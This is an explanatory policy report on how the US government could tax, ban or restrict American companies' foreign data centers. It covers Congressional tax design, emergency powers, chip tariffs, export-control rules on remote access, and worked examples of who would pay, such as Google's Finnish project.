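A tax that Congress passes later could still apply to projects that companies begin now. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked Congress to tax Americans' purchases of foreign stocks and bonds to slow the flow of dollars abroad. Congress took more than a year to pass this interest equalization tax, but applied it retroactively from the day after his request. However, the tax exempted direct investment, such as an American company's own foreign factory, which would include a data center.

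If Congress passed a tax, companies would have few ways to overturn it. Their best argument would be that it was a "direct" tax, a category that includes taxes on owning land and other property. The Constitution requires direct taxes to be divided among the states by population. That would be unworkable for buildings in Finland, so a yearly tax on the value of foreign data centers would be legally risky. Congress could avoid the problem by taxing an activity, such as operating a data center, or the income from it. A company usually has to pay a federal tax before suing for a refund, so a challenge could take years.

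### How tax law already treats foreign sites

Current law already gives companies some reasons to build at home. A company that buys servers for a US data center can deduct their full price from its taxable income in the first year (100% bonus depreciation). If it uses the servers mainly abroad, it has to spread the deduction over about five years.

The company gets the same total deduction, but later. For $1 billion of servers, the US deduction saves $210 million immediately at the 21% corporate tax rate. Spreading the same deduction evenly over five years saves $42 million a year. If the company's cost of capital is 8% a year, the delay costs it about $29 million, or 3% of the servers' price. The difference is trivial for the building, because companies write off commercial buildings over 39 years in the United States and 40 years abroad.

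This example assumes that the American parent owns the servers. Many foreign data centers belong to subsidiaries, such as Google's Tuike Finland. The profits of these subsidiaries fall under a US minimum tax on foreign income, against which companies can credit most of the tax they pay abroad. With that credit, the minimum rate has been about 14% since the start of 2026. Finland's corporate rate in 2026 is 20%, so Google would usually owe the United States little or nothing more on Finnish profits.

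Until the end of 2025, this minimum tax favored building abroad. It exempted profits equal to 10% of the value of a subsidiary's buildings and equipment, so a $1 billion data center could exempt up to $100 million of profit a year. Trump's 2025 tax law ended the exemption. It also set a rate of about 14%, instead of the normal 21%, on some of the income that companies earn from foreign customers through their US operations.

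Google announced its Finnish project eight months after these changes took effect. Tax differences of this size evidently matter less than plentiful electricity and the need to be near European customers. Congress would have to impose a much larger cost to change such decisions.

### What a drafted tax must specify

In August 2026, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed a tax on data centers inside the United States. He wants to raise money for workers and communities that the building boom and AI may harm, which is almost the opposite of Trump's purpose. But *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers*, by the committee's Democratic staff, answers many of the questions that Trump left open.

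| Question | Wyden's proposal | Trump's remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Location | United States; undecided on foreign sites that serve US customers | Other countries |
| Taxed amount | Gross receipts, or sales before costs | Not stated |
| Rate | A low single-digit percentage | "Tremendous" |
| Who pays | The data center's operator | Companies that "build" |
| Older equipment | Partial exemption for equipment from before 2024, except for the largest companies | Not stated |
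| Exclusions | Internet infrastructure, small in-house IT departments, most small local operators | Not stated |

The exemption for older equipment reduces an operator's tax in proportion to that equipment's share of the total. If an operator has $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025, its tax falls by 20%.

Data centers that have no sales are harder to tax. Meta runs Facebook on its own computers and doesn't bill itself for them, so a tax on receipts would collect nothing from those data centers. The staff would calculate a minimum figure from the cost of the equipment, yearly expenses such as rent and electricity, and a profit margin typical of technology companies. The operator would pay tax on this figure or its actual receipts, whichever was higher. The rule would cover companies with, for example, more than $25 billion of data-center assets.

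The tax would also cover a site that did more than half its work for a customer spending at least $2 billion a year on data-center services. The staff want to catch companies that control a site through long leases, guarantees or financing without owning it. OpenAI's arrangements abroad raise the same problem of control without ownership. But the staff would still charge the operator, so a similar American tax on foreign sites would have to reach operators such as Nscale in Norway, over which the United States has much less power.

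Wyden is concerned about foreign data centers because a tax on American ones could push work abroad. His staff wrote that foreign sites serving the US market needed "further consideration". They thought America's lead in advanced data centers and obstacles other than tax might prevent much of the avoidance anyway. If they extended the tax abroad, it would probably reach a Canadian site that served customers in New York, but not a Finnish one that served Europeans, which is the only kind that has angered Trump.

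Wyden also wants to end 100% bonus depreciation for new US data centers, which would remove most of their timing advantage over foreign ones. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff took comments until 31 August and planned to publish draft legal text in the fall. Trump's tax had not reached the white-paper stage by early December.

### An emergency ban

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) is the fastest way to impose a ban. The president must first declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes mainly from outside the United States. He can then prohibit transactions involving property in which a foreign country or one of its citizens or companies has an interest. The law would almost certainly cover a data center in Finland, since the project involves Finnish land, Finnish electricity contracts and a Finnish subsidiary.

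Trump could sign such an order in a day, and the Treasury Department would normally write the detailed rules. An emergency lasts a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end it earlier, but he can veto the resolution, so the new Democratic majority would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him.

Trump used IEEPA in 2025 to impose tariffs on most imports. The U.S. Supreme Court struck them down 6–3 on 20 February 2026. The law lets the president "regulate" imports, and the government argued that this included taxing them. It also argued that a president who may prohibit imports must be able to take the milder step of taxing them. The Court disagreed, reasoning that tariffs are meant to raise revenue and are therefore "different in kind, not degree" from the powers in the statute.

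The ruling therefore leaves the power to "prohibit" intact. The justices described the listed powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", and stopping Google from building in Finland fits the second description. They did not define the law's outer limits, but they found that it grants no power to raise revenue. A plan to ban foreign data centers and then sell permits to build them would therefore probably fail.

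#### How the justices might view a ban

The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the six justices who ruled against the tariffs disagreed about the "major questions doctrine". Under this doctrine, courts look for clear permission from Congress before accepting that an old law gives the executive branch a sweeping new power. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on it, while Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and Justice Kavanaugh argued for them that the doctrine should not extend to foreign-affairs laws.

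The dissenters would probably be sympathetic to a ban, so the government would need two more votes. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett could object that Congress never clearly allowed a president to stop ordinary investment in allied countries. But the government would have an easier case than it had on tariffs, because the statute mentions prohibition but not tariffs.

A ban would be most open to challenge over whether it addresses the threat used to justify it. IEEPA allows a president to use its powers only to "deal with" the emergency he has declared. In May 2025 the US Court of International Trade ruled against some of Trump's tariffs partly because they put pressure on foreign governments instead of dealing directly with drug trafficking. The Supreme Court did not decide that point. Google could similarly argue that closing a site in Finland does nothing to stop China from taking data centers.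 It could also point to the chips the Commerce Department approved for American-run sites in Qatar after Trump spoke.

Companies might also invoke IEEPA's exception for personal communications and for films, publications and other information. Federal judges relied on it in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. The argument would be weaker here, because limiting construction affects what people can watch or write much less directly than banning an app does.

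Even a successful lawsuit could come too late. Trump announced his first IEEPA tariffs on 1 February 2025, and they stayed in effect until the Supreme Court ruled more than a year later, because the lower courts suspended their own rulings during the appeals. A company challenging a construction ban would go to an ordinary federal court and might get a faster order. If it didn't, Google could lose a year of its two-year building period in Finland. Winning later would not restore that time, although an importer that wins may get its tariff money back.

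#### Earlier limits on investment abroad

A president has restricted American investment in friendly countries before. On 1 January 1968 Lyndon Johnson limited how much money US companies could send to their foreign businesses, with especially tight limits for much of continental Western Europe. He wanted to reduce the US balance-of-payments deficit and relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act, IEEPA's predecessor. The controls lasted until 1974. They are the closest precedent for a data-center ban, although Trump would have to explain how an American data center in an allied country is a threat, rather than point to a measurable outflow of dollars as Johnson could.

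The current outbound-investment rules are much narrower. President Biden ordered them under IEEPA in August 2023, and they took effect in January 2025. They restrict American investment in Chinese companies that work on advanced chips, quantum technology and some kinds of AI. Congress gave the program its own legal basis in December 2025 and extended it to a few other adversaries, including Russia and Iran. The program doesn't cover any of the allied or partner countries where American companies have announced large data centers.

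Trump could order a similar program for data centers and require American parent companies to stop their foreign subsidiaries from building them. The existing program's rules took effect almost 17 months after the order. A simple ban would be quicker, but officials would still have to define what it covered.

### Penalties depend on a rule

Trump has no general power to fine a company for a lawful investment. But if he issued an IEEPA ban, the law's existing penalties would apply to violations. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, so a company that spent $1 billion despite the ban could owe $2 billion. Deliberate violations can also lead to criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison for the individuals responsible.

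Congress could also pass a law creating a separate penalty for building without permission. If companies could build anyway by paying it, the penalty would work much like a tax.

### Chip tariffs

Tariffs are the only kind of tax Trump can still impose widely without a new law. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets a president restrict imports if the Commerce Department finds that they threaten national security. In *Learning Resources*, the Supreme Court contrasted IEEPA with Section 232, which refers to duties and gives the president broader discretion over how to limit imports.

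The Commerce Department started its chip investigation in April 2025, according to SEMI, the semiconductor industry's trade association, and sent Trump its findings on 22 December. *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), the proclamation he signed on 14 January 2026 and published in the Federal Register, imposed a 25% tariff from the next day. Because the investigation is complete, he could probably expand the tariff much faster than he created it.

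The tariff covers a small group of AI chips, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It exempts chips for US data centers, research, startups and several other uses, according to Thomson Reuters' *Trump administration imposes tariffs on advanced AI chips under Section 232 authority* (2026). *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff*, by the law firm White & Case, describes the taxed chips as those "not intended for use in the United States". Importers often get a tariff refunded when they re-export goods, but the accounting firm EY (2026) noted that this tariff does not allow that.

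In practice, this tariff doesn't affect most foreign data centers, even though its terms cover chips used in them and exempt chips used in American ones. A server shipped from an Asian factory to Finland, for example, never enters the United States, so nobody pays the US tariff on it.

The government could close that gap by making the chips pass through the United States. It does this for Nvidia's H200 sales to China by making testing in an American laboratory a condition of the export license. Similar license conditions for other countries, combined with the tariff, could add $250 million to the cost of $1 billion of chips. This is probably the closest Trump could come to a data-center tax without Congress. Companies could argue that it was in effect an export tax, which the Constitution forbids even Congress to impose.

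#### Using the exemption as leverage

Trump could also threaten the companies' American data centers. The trade publication Digitimes reported in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports* (Hsiao, 2026) that $143.2 billion of computer processing units entered the United States almost free of the chip tariff in the first half of 2026. At 25%, the tariff on all of them would have been nearly $36 billion. Trump could offer to keep the exemption only for companies that stopped building abroad.

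The administration already has a similar idea for chipmakers. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would not pay chip tariffs and that others should expect to, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026). Judges have usually given presidents wide discretion under Section 232. But the law concerns the danger from imports, and a company could argue that its data center in Finland has no bearing on whether a server imported to Texas threatens national security. That challenge would go to the Court of International Trade.

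The exemption was already uncertain before the threat. The Commerce Department was due to give Trump a review of the data-center chip market by 1 July but had not published one by 27 August, according to Stan's *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (2026). On 23 October, CCIA's *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026) described the exemption as still under review. The exemption applies only to US data centers above 100 megawatts.

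CCIA, a trade group for large technology companies, estimated that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would raise the cost of building an American data center by 15.6% and put at risk $900 billion of planned US investment from 2027 to 2031. The group has an interest in a high estimate, but it is hard to dispute that if Trump used such a tariff to discourage foreign data centers, he would make American ones more expensive.

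Another set of tariffs has so far excluded much of this equipment. Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 lets the US Trade Representative respond to unfair foreign practices after an investigation. In November, the office used it against countries it accuses of producing too much. *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져* (안, 2026) reports that the notice excludes chips and other goods covered by Section 232, as well as IT devices listed in its annex.

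The administration could also use Section 301 against data residency laws, which push American companies to build locally. It would first have to investigate the country and consult its government, which can take a year. The tariffs would apply to Indian goods, for example, not to an American company's data center in India. Trump's complaint on 20 November was about the companies, whereas Section 301 would suit a complaint that foreign governments force them to build abroad.

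### Contracts, permits and negotiated payments

Trump may not need to win any of these legal arguments if companies decide a dispute with him would hurt them too much. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle share a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion, and all four also sell to other federal agencies. The government can end most contracts for its own convenience, and a president can set some conditions for contractors to promote economy and efficiency. Courts disagreed about how far the power to set conditions goes when President Biden tried to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19.

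In 2019 the Pentagon gave Microsoft a cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and Amazon sued, claiming that Trump's hostility toward it had influenced the choice. A judge paused the work in February 2020, and the Pentagon canceled the contract in July 2021. Amazon never proved its claim in court, but the case shows that a company can delay a contract for a long time if it has a president's public remarks as evidence. Trump's remarks about Google and Finland would be useful in the same way.

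Permits give Trump less leverage. States and towns make most decisions about American data centers, although federal agencies control public land and some environmental approvals. In July 2025, Trump ordered agencies to speed up permits for large data centers. He could limit that help to companies that cooperate, but denying it to others would slow the construction he wants. A company could ask a court to overturn an unreasonable refusal or delay, but it would usually need to challenge an official decision, not a remark at a news conference.

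The best-known precedent for a negotiated payment dates from August 2025, when Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses. The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids export taxes and the export-control law forbids fees for license applications. But the companies wanted the sales and had little reason to sue. Nvidia reported later that month that the government had not published a rule requiring the payment.

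In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its more powerful H200 chip to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue, and the chip tariff of January 2026 set the same rate. The tariff taxes chips that enter the United States on their way elsewhere, apparently to give the payment a firmer legal basis. A private deal over foreign data centers could develop the same way, but the government would have less to offer Google in Finland, because Google doesn't need a US license for the building itself, while Nvidia needed permission to sell in China.

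Apple's experience suggests an outcome that would cost the companies less. In May 2025 Trump told Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, that he did not want the company building in India, and threatened a tariff of at least 25% on iPhones made outside the United States. In August, Apple promised to invest another $100 billion in the United States, and Trump said that companies building there would be exempt from his planned chip tariff. Apple kept making iPhones in India. The hyperscalers already plan to spend far more than $100 billion in the United States, so they could offer Trump a similar promise without canceling any foreign sites.

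## How do chip export licenses already limit foreign data centers?

US export controls cover many servers that the chip tariff doesn't. Under the foreign direct product rule, they apply to goods made abroad with certain American technology, including nearly all advanced AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-licensing office, can therefore require a license for a shipment between two foreign countries, such as a server with Nvidia chips sent from a factory in Taiwan to a data center in Malaysia. A host country can supply the land, building and electricity for a data center, but it can't easily find substitutes for the chips, which need replacing every several years.

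The US government doesn't require export licenses for every destination. Google needs no license to send AI chips to its own data center in Finland. The AI Diffusion Rule, issued in the last days of the Biden administration, would have required licenses worldwide, but BIS never enforced it. In November 2026 BIS formally withdrew that rule and issued a narrower one, aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips abroad and at five countries through which chips might reach China.

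### Why Chinese companies could rent what they couldn't buy

Since November 2023, a company headquartered in China has needed a US license to receive advanced AI chips, even at a site outside China. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. But BIS had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network, such as by renting it out, was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

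TikTok's owner, ByteDance, planned to do research and development on 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia through a local cloud operator, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. ByteDance would have needed a license to own the same chips in the same building, but not to use them through the operator. Nvidia had no objection and called the arrangement legal.

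### What the new rule restricts

The Bureau of Industry and Security kept most of its old position on renting computing power and applied the new restriction to the chips. Its published text requires a supplier to get a license if it has "knowledge" that advanced chips will go to a data center anywhere abroad that provides a significant volume of computing power to a restricted company. In export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a supplier can't avoid the rule by not asking. The rule also covers indirect access, such as renting through a reseller.

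The restricted companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Iran and North Korea. The rule applies based on where the customer has its headquarters, so it covers a data center in Norway that rents enough computing power to a Chinese company. The article instead describes the rule as covering data centers in the embargoed countries.

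"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. A B200 can perform about 4,500 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 36,000 TPP. A restricted customer reaches the threshold with about 333 B200s, or about 760 of the older H100s. ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia would have more than 100 times the threshold amount.

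According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule adds up the capacity of data centers that share resources and work as a unified whole, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several connected sites. The rule also covers changes of use. An operator that buys chips for European customers and later rents more than the threshold to a Chinese company needs a license at that point, even if it wasn't a party to the original export.

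BIS will review these applications case by case. It exempted commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose products or videos for each user, so ByteDance could still rent chips abroad to run TikTok's feed. The company could not use that exemption to train a chatbot.

The rule doesn't cover chips that stay in the United States, because no one exports them. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, points out that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Moving a data center from Finland to West Virginia would therefore free it from the rule's limits on remote access. Trump would need a separate domestic restriction to keep Chinese customers from using it.

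### The five countries

The second restriction depends on the destination. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are.

SemiAnalysis has some evidence that chips are diverted to China through Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues compared trade statistics and found that China reports importing 75 times more servers from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan reports shipping there. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it went first, so the gap suggests that servers pass through other countries. Some of these servers are ordinary machines that anyone may sell to China, but those that came through Malaysia and Indonesia had average values of $350,000 to $450,000, which is more typical of AI servers. The firm estimates, partly from private sources, that more than 1.5 gigawatts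 of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, over seven times the capacity of the first phase of Stargate UAE.

The exception to the five-country license covers US companies and their foreign subsidiaries, provided that the transaction is reported to the government. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter, reexporter or transferor, meaning whoever sends or hands over the chips, must file the report. For a direct purchase this would usually be the supplier, but a hyperscaler that moved its own chips from Singapore to Malaysia would have to report the move itself.

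It is less certain whether the exception covers rented chips. Morrison Foerster describes the qualifying companies as "ultimate consignees or end users". A hyperscaler that leases a building and installs its own servers, as Oracle usually does, clearly receives the chips. If a foreign company owned the chips and rented them all to a hyperscaler, the hyperscaler would have to argue that it was the end user.

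### When the rule took effect

News reports give different dates for the rule, partly because BIS put two dates on its announcement, though the legal dates are clearer. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026), the downloadable press release was dated 15 November, a Sunday, and the announcement page was dated 16 November.

| Date | Event or deadline |
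|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The Federal Register publishes it and it takes effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Qualifying shipments already on their way must arrive |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | Existing data centers with large restricted customers need a license to keep serving them |

The last deadline, 90 days after the rule took effect, applies to data centers that were already supplying restricted companies. It is not a general grace period for chip sales, as Johnson's article suggests. An operator that misses it would "face future export restrictions", which could mean it gets no more chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable, so an operator might challenge them.

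Trump made his threat the day after the rule took effect.

### Two buyers in Malaysia

Suppose an American hyperscaler and a Malaysian cloud operator each order 10,000 B200 chips for data centers near Kuala Lumpur. The table shows what each buyer's supplier would need, assuming the hyperscaler's supplier meets the reporting requirement.

| Use of the chips | American hyperscaler | Malaysian operator |
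|---|---|---|
| No restricted customers | No license | License for Malaysia |
| 300 chips rented to a Chinese AI company | No license | License for Malaysia |
| 1,000 chips rented to a Chinese AI company | License for remote access | License for Malaysia and for remote access |
| 1,000 chips running a Chinese retailer's recommendations | No license | License for Malaysia |

The 300 chips total 10.8 million TPP, just below the threshold, and the 1,000 chips total three times the threshold. Above the threshold, the hyperscaler loses its advantage, because the exception for American companies covers only the five-country license. For most other business, the hyperscaler can have its servers delivered while the Malaysian operator waits for a license decision. A wait of several months is expensive for a company that has borrowed to build a data center and can't yet rent it out.

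Trump's tax would have the opposite effect, because only the hyperscaler would pay it. If the hyperscaler gave up its site, BIS would have to either license the Malaysian operator to serve the same customers or leave those customers to look for Chinese chips.

The exception favors American ownership, so the two policies are hard to reconcile as an effort to have fewer data centers in Malaysia under any ownership. The rule also came from close to the president. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the writing of the rule to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which advises the president. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, on how unusual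 this is: "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

### Could BIS turn the rule against American builders?

The Commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Adding Finland would have little effect on Google while the exception for American companies remained. To stop Google from sending chips there, BIS would also have to remove the exception and explain why an American company in a NATO country was likely to divert chips to China.

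BIS could in principle issue a revised rule quickly, as it did the November rule. It relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to issue that one as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented. A revised rule would make chips harder to get, which is closer to Trump's talk of not allowing foreign data centers than to his tax.

### Suspended shipments and lost business

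The rule had an effect within a week. On 26 November the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). Dell and Supermicro, which build Nvidia's chips into servers, told buyers in those countries that Nvidia would not let them deliver the orders. It was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The report didn't mention Brazil or name any buyers, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia exempted American companies' orders. If Nvidia stopped every order while it worked out the paperwork, the exception had not yet helped the hyperscalers.

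One executive said there was no guidance on how to apply for a license, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nvidia pauses server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026), a summary of the same report. Nanos and colleagues wrote on 4 December that data-center operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects.

SemiAnalysis also tracks $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or canceled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That summary omits whose business it was and how much was delayed rather than canceled. Operators with Chinese tenants are the most likely to have lost business, because they face both a license requirement and frozen loans. The summary doesn't link the figure to Google, Microsoft or any other hyperscaler, so it would be wrong to count it as business that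 American companies lost. The figure also doesn't measure the effect of Trump's threat, though the period it covers includes the threat.

Host governments have had to respond to the US rule. Singapore's digital and trade ministries consulted affected companies and said they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to evade other countries' laws, EconoTimes reported. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved data-center projects once Washington officially communicated the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). By 1 December its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, was asking the United States which companies import Nvidia chips into Malaysia. He told parliament that the authorities lacked the customer records needed to enforce the controls, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for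 Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026).

### Licenses for the Gulf

American companies need licenses to ship chips to their own data centers in the Gulf. The November rule restored earlier license requirements for several groups of countries, including the group that contains Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The exception for companies with US headquarters applies only to the five newly listed countries. Microsoft therefore needs a license to ship chips to its own site in Abu Dhabi but not to its site in Malaysia.

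In November 2025, Microsoft said that under the Biden administration it had accumulated chips in the Emirates with the computing power of 21,500 Nvidia A100s, an older model. It had received licenses that September for the equivalent of 60,400 more. It needed the second approval despite its stake in G42 and the assurances that came with that stake.

The approvals for local companies are large but would not fill the planned sites. The late-2025 approval for the Emirates lets G42 buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At Loughton's 2.2 kilowatts per chip, these would use about 77 megawatts, less than two-fifths of Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts. To fill the rest with similar chips, the partners would need more approvals or chips licensed to American companies such as Oracle.

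The government has tended to reserve most of the chips for American operators. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary agreement would allow the Emirates 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Two-thirds of the chips in the Qatar approval of 23 November 2026 are for data centers that American companies run. This division matters commercially because Gulf investors can borrow and build more cheaply. SemiAnalysis' *AI Arrives in the Middle East* argued that they have a huge advantage over US hyperscalers in the cost of capital, but still judged the Gulf deals very good for American AI companies, partly because they tied the region to US technology before China could win it. A tax on the American operators would add to their Gulf competitors' cost advantage.

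Trump could stop much of the American expansion in the Gulf without a new tax or an emergency order, because the Bureau of Industry and Security could refuse the next licenses. The bureau would have the most leverage over sites that have no chips yet. A refusal would not remove chips already running, but their owners would eventually need a license to replace them.

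## How would the design of a tax change who pays?

We found no design for the tax in searches up to early December, so any account of who would pay depends on assumptions. We assume here that Congress taxes American companies on their foreign data centers at the same rate in every country. The broadest version would cover old and new data centers of every kind, as well as foreign subsidiaries and rented capacity.

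Drafters could narrow the tax in four ways, and the treatment of leases would create the largest differences in what the six companies pay. If the tax exempted rented capacity, OpenAI would pay almost nothing on its foreign capacity, while Google and Meta would pay for the foreign sites they own.

### New or existing sites

A tax on only new sites would fall most heavily on companies still building their foreign capacity. Nearly all of OpenAI's foreign capacity would count as new, and so would most of Google's Finnish project. Meta would benefit most, because its four large foreign sites were running years before the threat. Microsoft and Amazon would pay the tax on expansions but not on existing sites, which would give them an advantage over newcomers in the same country.

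Annual reports give an idea of how much more a tax on existing sites would cover. At the end of 2025, Alphabet had $66.5 billion of property, equipment and leased assets outside the United States, a quarter of its total. A 10% tax on those assets would come to about $6.6 billion, more than four times a 10% tax on the Finnish plan. Microsoft reported $175.2 billion of long-lived assets outside the United States in June 2026, up $33 billion in a year. That was 37% of its total, though the figure includes much besides data centers.

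Congress would also have to decide what "new" means, since a building lasts for decades and its chips for several years. The Senate Finance Committee Democratic Staff's proposed tax on American sites would exempt older equipment rather than older buildings. Under a similar rule, Meta's 2013 data center in Luleå would gradually become taxable as Meta replaced the servers. If Congress exempted whole buildings instead, Meta could fill Luleå with new AI chips without owing the tax.

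### US parents or foreign subsidiaries

A tax on only the sites that the US parent holds directly would collect very little. Google is building its Finnish sites through a subsidiary, Tuike Finland, and Microsoft runs much of its foreign business through an operations center in Ireland. Microsoft's $175.2 billion figure covers assets controlled by companies outside the United States, so a parent-only tax would miss all of it. Amazon, Meta and Oracle probably also use subsidiaries, and could transfer to them any sites the parent holds directly.

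If Congress included subsidiaries, it would need to decide how much ownership counts. US tax law generally treats a foreign company as controlled when large American shareholders own more than half of it. By that test, Microsoft's minority stake in the Emirati company G42 would not count. If the tax were instead proportional to each owner's stake, Microsoft would owe tax on part of Stargate UAE through its share of G42, while OpenAI might pay nothing.

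### Owned or leased capacity

Microsoft owns many foreign sites but could rent more of them. In June 2026 it had $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet begun, mainly for data centers, with terms of up to 20 years. Its annual report doesn't break these down by country.

A tax on buildings alone would largely spare Oracle, which usually rents them. The other companies would also pay much less than under a tax that included the machines inside, because most data center spending goes to those machines.

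If tenants had to pay, OpenAI would lose its advantage. Besides its projects in Abu Dhabi and India, it has reserved AI capacity at two Malaysian data centers through the operator Firmus, according to 凤凰网. Other AI developers would also pay. The same article reports that in September Anthropic leased a campus in Queensland, Australia, with a planned capacity of 2.16 gigawatts, nearly twice that of OpenAI's firmest foreign plans.

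### AI facilities or all data centers

An AI-only tax would help Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, which do a lot of ordinary cloud business, but it would not help OpenAI. Google and Meta use AI to rank search results and posts as well as to run chatbots, so a broad definition of AI could cover nearly all their data centers.

In July 2026 Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to remove a tax break for AI data centers, which it defines as sites that use at least 20% of their capacity to develop or operate AI. Congress could work from this definition, but Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill doesn't explain how to measure the 20%.

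Whether a data center crosses the threshold can depend on how its AI use is measured. A site could have 10 racks of AI servers that draw 120 kilowatts each and 90 racks of ordinary servers that draw 10 kilowatts each. AI would then account for 10% of the racks but 57% of the electricity. Lautz and colleagues at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, had to assume what share of data centers would cross the threshold, and used 35%, 50% and 70% in their three revenue estimates.

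The table compares each narrower version with the broadest tax. The entries are inferences from what the companies have disclosed about their sites.

| Company | New sites only | US parent only | Owned sites only | AI facilities only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Older sites escape; most of Finland does not | Finland escapes | Little saving | Depends on whether search counts as AI |
| Microsoft | Large saving | Very large saving | Large saving, and it could rent more | Ordinary cloud sites escape |
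| Amazon | Large saving, but expansions in Frankfurt and elsewhere pay | Probably a very large saving | Some saving, since it leases some sites | Some saving; mixed sites are hard to classify |
| Meta | Very large saving | Probably a very large saving | Jamnagar in India escapes; its own sites pay | Depends on whether ranking posts counts as AI |
| Oracle | Some saving, but new machines may pay | Probably a very large saving | Large if the tax covers buildings, small if it covers servers | Ordinary cloud sites escape |
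| OpenAI | Almost no saving | Pays almost nothing | Pays almost nothing | No saving |

### A worked example: Google in Finland

Suppose the government imposed a one-off charge on the full $15 billion or so that Google plans to spend in Finland. The charge would be about $1.5 billion at a rate of 10% and about $3.75 billion at 25%. Both rates are invented for this example.

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's capital spending was $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The two charges equal about 2.9% and 7.3% of that. If spending continued at that pace, even the higher charge would be less than 1% of capital spending over the project's two years. But Alphabet has less spare cash than its profits suggest. In that quarter it spent $9.1 billion more on property and equipment than its operations brought in, and it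 raised over $40 billion by selling notes and shares.

Alphabet could afford the charge, so its decision would depend more on the project's return. If Google expected $2.25 billion a year from its $15 billion investment, the return would be 15%. The 25% charge would raise the project's cost to $18.75 billion and lower the return to 12%. Google might still go ahead if its other options were worse.

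A **tax on profits** would produce a much smaller bill. A data center under construction has no profit to tax. Once it opened, Tuike Finland's income would depend on what other Google companies paid it for computing, and related companies have some room under tax rules to set those prices. Suppose its costs were $3 billion a year and it charged 5% more than that. A 25% tax on the $150 million profit would raise $37.5 million a year, so it would take a century to match the one-off charge.

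Alphabet's accounts show a similar gap between assets and profits. In 2025 its foreign operations earned $15.2 billion before tax, less than 10% of the company's total, although a quarter of its long-lived assets were abroad. A 10% tax on those profits would raise about $1.5 billion a year, the same as a one-time 10% charge on Finland.

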